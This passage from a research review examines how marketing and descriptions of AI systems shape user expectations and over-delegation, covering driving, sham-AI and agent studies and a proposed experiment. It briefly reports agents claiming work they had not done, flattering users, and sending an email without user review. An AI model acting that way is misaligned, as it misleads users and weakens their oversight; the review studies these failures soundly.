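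The drivers also had a visual task throughout, so the researchers could see when they turned their attention to the road. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description began doing this only after experiencing one system failure. The missing information left them less prepared for one drive, though they caught up later.

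These results are compatible with those of Singer and Jenness, because the simulated route included the failures that the idealised description had left out. Experience corrected drivers' beliefs about the problems they encountered. They gradually forgot the imaginary problems because nothing on the route reminded them. In a follow-up on real roads, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust settled at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, but they too tended to forget limits they had not encountered.

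Later research has mostly found the same forgetting. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, questioned 29 people before and after a short instructional video about a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot, and again after a drive on a German motorway. The drive made their beliefs more accurate, a better result than Singer and Jenness found, but their knowledge became less complete, particularly about limits they had not encountered. Everyone saw the same video, so the experiment does not show what would have happened after an exaggerated one.

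The evidence on trust is more mixed. Kraus and colleagues (2019) found that trust fell after a malfunction and then recovered, whereas it did not recover in Beggiato and Krems's idealised group. A company that oversells its product therefore may not lose customers' trust later, and a regulator can't rely on disappointed customers to correct the market.

Later findings on takeovers don't all match those of Körber and colleagues either. *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers’ Mental Models* (2024) reports a simulator study of 45 people who had learned either all of the relevant limits and activation requirements or only a third of them. The partly informed group needed the half-hour drive to understand the system as well as the fully informed group did at the start. Complete information also improved how people relied on the system, but it had no effect on how quickly or how well they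 took over. The result may differ because leaving out facts is a different manipulation from praising the system. The effect on takeovers may also be smaller than the six collisions suggest.

Studies that compare drivers without changing what they were told offer weaker support, because people who know more about a system may be more careful in general. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, links higher trust to less attention to monitoring. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* describes an experiment by Gaspar and colleagues in which drivers who understood adaptive cruise control well responded faster when it failed to detect something ahead.

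Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared the two explanations directly in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*. In the study, 26 people, some of them regular users of the system, had to react when the cruise control failed. Users' reactions depended on what they believed the system could do, while their trust in it had no detectable effect. A study this small could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but the result is another reason to ask users about the system's specific limits instead of relying on a trust score.

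## Experiments on AI labels and descriptions

Singer and Jenness could not say how much of their drivers' confidence was misplaced, because they had not measured how well the car handled each situation. Some experiments on AI products avoid this problem with a design borrowed from drug trials. Some patients in a trial take a sugar pill that they believe may contain the drug, so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effect of expecting it to work. In an AI placebo experiment, researchers tell people that a product contains AI when it does not. In a related design, they give people different descriptions of the same working product. Because only the description changes, any difference in what people believe or do comes from the description.

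Overestimation is easy to measure when a supposed AI helper has no effect, because any help people expect from it is an overestimate.

The main weakness of these experiments is that participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The experiments may also exaggerate how much ordinary marketing changes expectations, because a researcher explaining a machine in a laboratory is probably more persuasive than a slogan on a box.

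### An ordinary mouse with two AI stories

Some companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" when the only addition is a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested the effect of such a label by itself. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse.

Each student used the mouse under three descriptions, in varying order. In one, the researchers called it a standard mouse. In another, they said machine learning would smooth out jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the third, they said a sensor under the student's left hand would read signals such as heart rate and adjust the cursor to match. Both AI stories were false. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the first more believable, and no student suspected a deception when interviewed afterwards.

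The task was based on Fitts' Law, a standard model of how long people take to hit a target. The difficulty of a target is log₂(2D/W), where D is its distance and W is its width, so doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Throughput is difficulty divided by movement time. The researchers adjusted the width to reflect how widely each person's clicks scattered, so that people could not score high by clicking quickly but carelessly. Each student made 675 clicks.

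| Measure | Standard mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Both AI stories raised expectations by about two points on the seven-point scale. Students rated how well they would do compared with the other versions, so anyone who expected the AI to help had reason to rate the standard mouse lower. The ratings are good evidence that students expected an improvement, but not of how large they expected it to be.

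None of the other measures changed reliably. The difference in usability was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.02), but the data did not meet that test's assumptions, and the difference was not significant in a more suitable test (p = 0.10). The lower score for the biosensor version is also hard to attribute to its description, because students had to keep one hand still on a sensor, and one mentioned having to "concentrate on my hand".

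The interviews were less clear-cut than the questionnaires. Many students described the "predictive AI" mouse as smoother or faster, and one liked that it needed smaller hand movements. A researcher who had only interviewed them might have concluded that the AI worked.

### How strong the evidence of no effect is

Von Felten and colleagues chose a sample of 28 to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In this design, that means a gap of about half a standard deviation between the standard mouse and the two AI versions. Under the same assumptions, the study would miss an effect half that size almost three times in four, so a non-significant result is weak evidence against small effects.

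Approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, show which effects remain possible. The biosensor story could have reduced workload by up to 9 points or increased it by up to 2. The predictive story could have cut missed clicks from 9% to about 7%, or slightly increased them. The interval for throughput is much narrower, from about 1% slower to 4% faster with the biosensor story, because each student's speed hardly varied between versions.

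The study is therefore good evidence that the stories did not make people much faster, but only weak evidence that they did not change how much effort it took to use the mouse.

### Earlier experiments with sham AI

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments in which people unscrambled words. The first analysed results from 255 people in three groups. One group read that the system would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes, another that an AI would judge their stress through the webcam, and the third that they would get no help. Everyone received the same 20 puzzles. The description about mistakes raised expectations, but the effect of the webcam description was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The groups solved 71%, 68% and 71% of the puzzles respectively, and neither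 of the first two differed significantly from the group told to expect no help.

In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the webcam "AI" and 40 without it. Before each round, they estimated how many they would get right:

| | With the sham AI | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 24.4 | 21.1 | 3.3 |
| Solved | 24.5 | 24.3 | 0.2 |

People's forecasts for the AI round were almost exactly right on average, but people wrongly credited the AI with about three puzzles that they could solve without it. A researcher who compared only the forecast and the score for that round would have found no overestimation. Researchers could also miss overestimation of a real assistant if they asked people only how well they would do with its help, because people might overrate the assistant and underrate themselves.

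This experiment also gives better evidence that the description had no effect on performance than a non-significant test would. Kosch and colleagues calculated that the scores were 7.7 times as likely if the description made no difference as under their alternative hypothesis, that it made some difference. Even after finishing both rounds, people still wrongly rated their performance as higher with the AI.

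People who expected more from the AI tended to solve more puzzles with it (r = 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for the idea that expectations affect performance, but they did not assign people to hold high or low expectations. Practice could also explain the correlation, since it could have raised both the expectations and the scores of people who got the AI round second.

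### When the description is negative

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether positive descriptions of an AI system raise users' expectations and negative ones lower them. The 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Some read that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. Others read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". Everyone then did the task twice, once with the AI supposedly on and once with it supposedly off, but neither round involved any AI.

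Both groups expected to do better with the AI on. On average across estimates made before and after the task, they credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers out of 200. The actual difference in accuracy, 90.1% against 89.4%, amounts to between one and two answers.

Kloft and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards expecting AI to help, whatever they read about it. But their data are also consistent with a modest effect of the description. On a seven-point question about overall performance, people who read the negative description were about half a point less optimistic, with a 95% interval from a full point less optimistic to very slightly more. The experiment had no neutral description, so it can't show what people would have expected without praise or criticism.

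A follow-up with 90 people online suggests that some participants had not taken in the criticism. Everyone in the follow-up read the negative description, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The other half expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer the questions expected about 3 more, though they were still slightly optimistic about their speed and overall performance. An unfavourable description can therefore lower expectations if people absorb it, which matters for the design of warnings.

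People did respond slightly faster in the letter task with the sham AI "on", averaging 604 milliseconds compared with 611 with it "off". Kloft and colleagues fitted a model that treats each choice as gathering evidence until there is enough to answer. With the AI on, people seemed to gather evidence faster and require slightly more of it, which is closer to extra care than to complacency. The 7-millisecond difference is less certain than it looks, because the analysis of response times allowed people to differ in their general speed but not in how they reacted to the AI.

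### What the word "AI" adds

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, varied only the term for an automated decision-making system. In their first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. Those given "artificial intelligence" rated the system as more competent than did those given "algorithm", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model", though not clearly more competent than did those given "computer". But the term made no significant difference when the researchers asked how well the system would do 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, compared with a human.

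In the second study, 622 people read about a decision at work made by a manager or by a system with one of six names. They trusted the system less when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm". Of the six names, they trusted "sophisticated statistical model" the most for evaluating employees and the least for assigning maintenance jobs. A high competence rating for the word "AI" is therefore poor evidence that people will trust an AI product with a particular task.

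The effect of an AI label also depends on what the AI is compared with. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people in two studies identical medical advice and varied its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less worth following when it was attributed to AI than when it was attributed to a physician. This is compatible with the result of the mouse experiment, which compared AI with an ordinary mouse. An AI label may raise expectations of a gadget but lower expectations of a service that people associate with a trained professional.

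Whether people follow a system's advice is a more direct measure of reliance than any rating. In *AI Washing*, Leffrang and Mueller (2023) ran two online experiments with financial incentives, in which people estimated quantities with the help of advisers. People took more of a human adviser's advice when a label made the adviser sound more expert, although the advice was the same. Relabelling an algorithm changed what people said about it, but there was no sign that it changed how much of its advice they took. This second result is more informative because the first shows that the method could detect the effect of a label.

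A different label did change behaviour in *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five studies with incentives and 1,167 participants. People used algorithms more in financial and medical tasks when a label described the algorithm as "learning". One likely reason is that "learning" suggests that accuracy should improve, whereas "AI" mainly describes the technology. If so, a product's label may matter less than the specific claims printed beside it. Greater use isn't necessarily over-reliance, though, since an algorithm's advice is often better than a person's own guess.

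Falsely claiming to use AI may do a company little harm, even when people learn that the claim is false. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) compared firms that falsely claimed to use AI with firms that falsely denied it. Only the false denial made people judge the firm more harshly. In the version of the study with 401 participants, it also made people less willing to buy.

### Metaphors, motives and human-like wording

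Product descriptions often compare an AI system to a person. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told people that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler". Another group saw no metaphor. The chatbot was really a hired customer-support worker, who did not know which description each person had seen. The researchers analysed 140 people's answers.

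Before the chat, people expected the chatbot to be more usable if the metaphor describing it suggested high competence (3.10 on a five-point scale, against 2.41 for low competence). After the chat, they rated the "toddler" and "teenager" chatbots higher (4.02) than the "professional" and "executive" ones (3.58). They were also more willing to keep using the chatbots they had expected less of.

Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. The opposite is assimilation, in which people perceive what they expected to, as Kosch and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Researchers who survey users only after they have tried the product could therefore find that an overstated description lowered opinions of it and miss that the description had first raised them.

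A company can still gain from describing its chatbot as competent. When Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 other people how likely they were to try each chatbot, those described as competent scored 2.95 and those described as less competent scored 1.50. The descriptions had little effect on the conversations themselves. The types of words people used did not differ significantly, although people wrote more to chatbots with "warm" descriptions, averaging 101 words compared with 82 for the others.

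In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told each participant that a mental-health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part. Half used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and half used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s. Of those told the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People in the "caring" group also rated its advice as more effective.

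The description also changed what people wrote. Those who believed the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, and it answered more positively in turn. This complicates the placebo design, because two people can start with the same chatbot and receive different replies. If the "caring" group rates the advice higher, part of the difference may be that their advice was better or friendlier. With a language model, researchers need to save the replies and have someone who doesn't know the descriptions judge them.

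Human-like wording had little or no average effect on trust in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). The study used short descriptions of 16 invented products, each written with and without words that suggested a mind, a body or a will. The 954 participants saw pairs of products, one in each style. About two-thirds of the participants were asked which product they would trust more for their own use, and they chose the human-like version 51% of the time.

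The result for personal assistants is more relevant to products like Dots. Across the two studies, people preferred the human-like version for their own use 56% of the time (p = 0.004). But when Inie and colleagues asked which assistant would give better output, people chose the human-like one only 51% of the time. The wording may have made the assistants more appealing without making them seem more accurate. Because people had to pick one, the results also don't show how much they trusted either, and some wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

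### Why actions change less than expectations

These experiments often changed people's stated expectations but changed their actions less reliably, partly because many tasks gave them few decisions to make. Expecting help doesn't give anyone the ability to unscramble a word, and a person clicking on targets has no work to hand over and no output to check. Stable scores on such tasks are evidence that a description doesn't improve performance, but they don't show that it leaves reliance unchanged. In the driving experiments, where people could choose to take their hands off the wheel, the description did affect their behavior. Kloft and colleagues also cite earlier work by Villa and colleagues in which high expectations of a sham AI led people to take more risks.

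Taking advice is also a choice, and the evidence on it is mixed. The labels that Leffrang and Mueller put on algorithms had no detectable effect, but the "learning" label had one. Low stakes alone don't explain this, because both sets of experiments offered incentives. It is also unclear which way low stakes should push the results. Someone who loses nothing by a mistake has little reason to look past the label, but also little reason to care whether the help is good.

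Small samples explain some of the null results. If a description reduced the share of people who check an agent's work from 60% to 50%, a study that showed each person only one description would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few of the experiments that observed behaviour had close to that many. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the word puzzles, where the data favoured no effect, or for the mouse's throughput, which the researchers measured precisely.

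Feedback may explain why some expectations persist after people use a system and others don't. Khadpe and colleagues' participants could see whether the chatbot found a suitable hotel, and their opinions soon departed from the description. Kosch and colleagues' participants couldn't easily tell whether an AI was choosing their puzzles, and they continued to believe it had helped. An agent that sends emails and compares prices is probably closer to the second case, because users notice many of its errors late or never. Its description might then influence users for longer than the chatbot experiment suggests, but testing this directly would require following them for weeks.

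Strong prior beliefs about AI mainly explain why different AI descriptions often have similar effects. The biosensor story was more elaborate than the predictive one but raised expectations by almost the same amount, and participants who read the negative description in the letter task generally believed that AI helps. Experiments that compare two AI descriptions can therefore miss the effect of calling a product AI in the first place. Prior beliefs explain the gap between expectations and actions less well, because expectations did change in several experiments. Some participants in those experiments may not have changed their minds enough to think checking was unnecessary.

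These experiments also provide limited evidence about today's marketing, because none showed people a launch page, benchmark score or demonstration video for a current assistant or agent and then recorded which tasks they handed over. Khadpe and colleagues came closest to using real marketing when they asked 50 people to rate the published descriptions of five chatbots, including Replika, "the AI companion who cares". The raters thought the descriptions suggested a level of competence between that of a "recent graduate" and a "trained professional", but they did not use the chatbots.

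## Measuring over-delegation to assistants and agents

Most existing measures of delegation come from experiments on advice, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person decides what to do with it. These measures only partly suit agents, because someone who hands over a job usually has no answer of their own to compare with the agent's.

### Measures for advice

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first are the most informative, since agreement could mean that the person reached the same answer alone. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use three measures for these cases:

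- switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements
- over-reliance = changes to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI is wrong
- under-reliance = refusals to change ÷ disagreements in which the AI is right

Suppose two people each disagree with an AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 60 of those cases. The first person switches to the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right and 10 of the 40 where it is wrong. The second switches in 33 of the 60 and 22 of the 40. Both have a switch rate of 55%, but their over-reliance rates, the share of the AI's wrong answers they switch to, are 25% and 55%. The switch rate alone doesn't show that the second person follows good and bad advice equally often.

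Some researchers also count it as over-reliance when a person starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it. This can attribute to the AI a mistake the person would have made anyway. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer pair of measures that avoids this problem. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. When a question has only two possible answers, these equal 100% minus under-reliance and 100% minus over-reliance, respectively.

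For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer). If someone guesses that a repair will cost $100, sees the AI's estimate of $200 and settles on $150, the weight of advice is 50%. Whether that weight was appropriate depends on the actual cost of the repair.

### Trust and switching

Srinivasan and Thomason tested how closely these measures follow trust. Sixty laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI, which was right 64% of the time for half of the laypeople and 71% of the time for everyone else. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

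The more people trusted the AI before a problem, the more often they switched to its answer, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. People who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, whether right or wrong, which supports Raees and Papangelis's point about trust scores.

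The correlations look stronger than they would for individual decisions because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged everyone's decisions at each level of trust before correlating them, which removes most of the variation between people. They also did not assign trust at random. Doctors who trusted the AI less may have known more about the diseases, which would also have helped them reject wrong diagnoses. Participants' trust came largely from watching the AI succeed or fail, so an advertisement that raised trust by the same amount might change behaviour less.

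### Measures for agents

Ibrahim and colleagues explain why measures designed for advice fail when people use language models. A long conversation has no single moment of decision, people can accept half of an answer, and many requests have no correct answer to score against. With agents, people also decide how much power to give the system before they see any output. A study of agents therefore needs several measures.

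| Measure | How to calculate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks handed over | Tasks given to the agent ÷ tasks available | Handing over a task may be a good choice |
| Permissions granted | Kinds of action allowed without approval ÷ kinds offered | Many people keep the default |
| Spending limit | Largest purchase allowed without approval | It also depends on wealth and caution |
| Share of work checked | Results inspected ÷ results delivered | Opening a result is not the same as checking it |
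| Errors let through | Wrong results accepted ÷ wrong results delivered | The researcher must know which results are wrong |

The last two measures can diverge. If a person checks 60% of an agent's results and catches 70% of the errors in those results, they catch 42% of all errors and miss 58%. An advertisement could raise that 58% by making people check less often or less carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors and tracking whether people open an answer's sources, which together would help separate the two effects. For written work, they suggest measuring how much people change a draft, but this is harder to interpret because someone who changes nothing may have read a good draft carefully.

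Spending limits can also reveal small changes in belief. Suppose that a wrong purchase wastes half its price and that reviewing a purchase takes $2 worth of time. If the agent gets 10% of purchases wrong, anything over $40 is worth reviewing, because 10% of half of $40 is $2. A buyer who thinks the error rate is 2% would set the limit at $200. People also set limits for reasons unrelated to the agent's reliability, so limits are better for comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups than for inferring one person's beliefs.

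### When delegation is excessive

Suppose an agent gets 10% of bookings wrong, each wrong booking costs $200, and a $5 check catches every error in time to fix it for free. An unchecked booking then loses $20 on average, so checking saves an average of $15 per booking. The break-even error rate is $5 ÷ $200 = 2.5%. As in the earlier example of a $60 mistake, the decision to check depends on whether the person believes the error rate is above or below break-even.

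| Believed error rate | Loss they expect without checking | What they should do, given that belief | Real average cost per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $12 | Check | $5 |
| 4% | $8 | Check | $5 |
| 2% | $4 | Skip the check | $20 |

An advertisement that lowers the believed rate from 6% to 4% doesn't change the user's decision here. Lowering it from 4% to 2% costs the user $15 per booking, although the change in belief is the same size. A study that used only one kind of task could therefore miss a harmful message because the stakes were too high or too low for the change in belief to affect the decision. Varying the loss would be better. With the same $5 check, losses of $50, $100, $200 and $400 have break-even rates of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%.

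Real checks miss some errors. If the $5 check catches only half of them, it still saves $5 per booking (0.10 × 0.5 × $200 − $5), but the break-even error rate rises to 5%, so someone who believes the rate is 4% would now skip the check too. When errors are hard to spot, people therefore have less reason to look for them, as well as a smaller chance of finding them.

Deciding whether to hand over a task is separate from deciding whether to check the result. Suppose that making the booking yourself takes $12 worth of time and goes wrong 1% of the time, for a total expected cost of $14. Using the agent costs $5 if you check its work and $20 if you don't, so handing over the booking is worthwhile only if you check. The number of tasks people hand over is therefore a poor measure of over-delegation unless the researcher also records whether they check the agent's work.

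People can also check too much. If the agent gets only 1% of bookings wrong, an unchecked booking loses $2 on average, so a $5 check costs $3 more than it saves. A toned-down advertisement that led people to check everything would leave them worse off.

Outside an experiment, researchers rarely know how much an error would harm a particular person or how much of a burden a check would be for that person. A parent with a sick child may sensibly skip a check that would be worthwhile on a quiet evening. Researchers can still identify clear cases of over-delegation, such as letting an agent with a 10% error rate pay the rent unsupervised, but they usually can't say whether leaving one email unread was a mistake.

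### Watching people use real agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the marketing of 102 agent products and found three main kinds of advertised use: operating other software, creating things like slides, and research or advice. They then watched 31 people who were new to agents try OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus. Each person thought aloud while spending up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making a slide deck.

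Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Many did not notice the errors. Operator generally froze without an error message, and some participants blamed their computer or themselves. Average usability scores for each task and agent still ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, and participants gave generous ratings even when tasks failed. A company that surveyed only satisfaction would have missed much of the trouble people had.

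Some participants expected too little of the agent. One thought they would have to supply the source material for their slides and was pleased when the agent did the research. Others broke the job into steps and asked for only the first, which the agent treated as the whole task.

Shome and colleagues call these problems failures of the expectations that marketing sets. This claim goes further than their evidence, because each session consisted of two tasks and an interview, and participants were not shown an advertisement first. The 14 of 31 also can't be used as a failure rate for agents, since the researchers chose simple tasks they had already found to be feasible. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT agent.

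In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. After each of five tasks, they answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
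| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. One had asked it to send the email but still expected to review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had not acted without their approval. However, the email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so its quality may explain some of the unease.

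People can regret delegating an action even when the decision was reasonable at the time, so delegation regret is not the same as over-delegation. The study still shows why researchers should record permissions separately for each kind of action. Students who wanted to approve an email were fairly relaxed about letting the agent search their files, and a single trust score would average these two attitudes.

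Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine of 45 tasks, from booking travel to help with emotional distress. The level of automation people wanted, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.47 points higher for each additional point of trust on a five-point scale. But respondents rated how much they would hand over if an AI could do the whole task, so their answers leave out much of the doubt about competence that would hold people back in practice.

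The survey and the OpenClaw study also suggest that what people say they want may not match how they react. In the survey, communication had the highest share of answers in favour of complete automation, at 25%, yet none of the 20 students in the OpenClaw study was comfortable when an agent sent an email without a review. The comparison is loose because the studies had different participants and the survey's communication category covered five kinds of task, but it is still a reason to observe delegation instead of asking people about it.

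### Failures that people notice and remember

Asking users what went wrong is also unreliable. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to develop a list of 23 ways agents depart from what users expect. They then asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure of this kind, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types.

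The same people recognised many more failures when they read short scenarios. Of the 16 who read about an agent flattering its user too much, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the 23 types of failure, how often people recalled a failure was essentially uncorrelated with how often they recognised it (−0.06). A survey that asks Dots customers to remember mistakes would therefore probably undercount them, perhaps badly.

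Users also thought that the most serious failures would be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). One common failure in the Reddit posts was an agent reporting work it had not done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. Because of this kind of failure, one participant in the study had started reviewing every code change directly. Researchers should therefore not count reading the agent's own summary as a check.

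People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice, and were more willing to keep delegating, than people who had only imagined it. They may have learned how to deal with it, since they more often proposed practical remedies such as checking by hand. Alternatively, people who were badly hurt by a failure may have stopped using agents, which would have kept them out of a study of frequent users.

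### Approval and oversight in usage logs

Logs record what users do, so they don't depend on users' memories or stated intentions. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's logs for Claude Code, its coding agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. This share rises above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary by JC AI Wiki.

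The rate at which people interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%, so these users are not necessarily growing careless. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which could be better or worse oversight. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a blog's copy of Anthropic's analysis, adds that the default settings required manual approval of each action. Some of the increase in automatic approval may therefore come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

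Anthropic has since changed that default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and that reviewing them can become a habit. The 97% figure can't establish over-reliance by itself, because if 99% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

A test is much more informative when it includes known dangers. The website Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing manual approval, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

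Hyrax also notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That is plausible, although users may also reject plans more often than requests because even a harmless plan may not be what they wanted. In either case, the number of approvals a product asks for is a poor measure of how much its users check.

### Why observation can't show that marketing is to blame

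None of these studies compared people who had seen different messages. The logs record approvals, but not whether a user came to the product through an advertisement, a colleague or an employer's instructions. People may check little because they believed a slogan, or because they are short of time, have low-risk tasks or know from experience that the agent does their kind of work well.

Comparing behaviour before and after a campaign has the same weakness as comparing polls, and the customers may also change. If Dots made more purchases without a review after OpenAI opened the product to people paying $20, the reason might be that the new customers were less experienced than the earlier ones or were buying cheaper things.

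The logs also can't rule out that the marketing misled users. If a product requires users to approve every payment, they could believe the boldest claims about it and the logs would still show an approval for each payment. Anthropic's test suggests that users would check very little before giving many of those approvals.

### An experiment from message to action

To attribute over-delegation to a message, a researcher has to assign the message at random and then watch what people do with an agent whose errors the researcher already knows. For the hypothetical agent Courier, whose page tells readers to "Hand it over and move on", the experiment could run as follows:

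1. Recruit adults who might pay for an agent and randomly assign them to see Courier's real page, a toned-down page or no page. The toned-down page has the same layout and length but more modest, accurate wording. Everyone also reads two neutral sentences about what Courier does.
2. Ask how many of 100 tasks Courier would complete correctly. Half of each group answers before using it and half afterwards, because the question itself may prompt people to check.
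3. Give everyone the same 20 paid tasks. For each one, they choose whether to do it themselves or hand it to Courier, and then whether to check the result before accepting it.
4. Repeat the exercise with new tasks a week later, and again a week after that.

The payments should reproduce the stakes of the booking example. Participants could lose $2 of their payment for accepting a wrong result and 5 cents for each check, which keeps the example's 40-to-1 ratio of $200 to $5. Ten of the tasks could be bookings, with Courier getting one wrong. The other ten could be simple reminders, on which it errs 1% of the time. Participants would then earn more on average by checking only the bookings than by checking everything or nothing.

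Courier's results should be recordings of the real product's work, including its mistakes. If the agent ran live, some participants would see more failures than others because of luck or how they worded their requests. Recordings are somewhat less realistic, because participants can't steer the agent while it works.

Charging participants 5 cents to press a button that reveals any error lets researchers calculate the break-even rate exactly, but real checking takes attention. Some participants could instead check a booking by opening it and comparing it with the request. This would show whether the page makes people miss errors when they check, as well as whether it makes them check less often.

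The three groups separate explanations that the driving experiments could not. Suppose 40% of people who see the real page leave a booking unchecked, compared with 30% of those who see the toned-down page. If 30% of people who see no page also leave it unchecked, the real page made people less careful. If 40% do, the real page made no difference, and the toned-down page made people more careful. The company's wording would then have done no additional harm, although the toned-down wording would have helped.

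The results can also be converted into money. With the stakes in the original example, an unchecked booking costs $15 more on average than a checked one, so a 10-percentage-point rise in unchecked bookings adds an average of $1.50 per booking across the whole group. If the real page also led people to stop checking reminders, that would save them money and should count in its favour.

### Whether experience corrects the effect

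The repeated rounds test whether people learn. Many existing studies can't test this because, as Raees and Papangelis found, research on reliance has mostly measured one-off interactions. In the driving experiments, people corrected their beliefs mainly about limits they had encountered. This problem could be worse with agents, because someone who never checks an agent's work may never find out about an error.

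For this reason, at the end of each round, half of each group should learn about every error they accepted, and the other half only about the errors they caught themselves. If the difference between the real and toned-down pages disappears only among those told about every error they accepted, experience corrects the message only when errors come to light. Whether a company is right to claim that customers soon learn the product's limits would then depend on how often its mistakes become obvious.

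Luck can also delay users from learning how often an agent fails. An agent that gets 10% of bookings wrong has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9 to the power of 10). So about a third of new users would see nothing in their first ten bookings to contradict a bold advertisement, however carefully they checked.

### How many people the experiment needs

The simplest main outcome is whether each person leaves one particular booking unchecked. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

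n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who skip the check in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The part in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary from person to person. For a rise from 30% to 40%,

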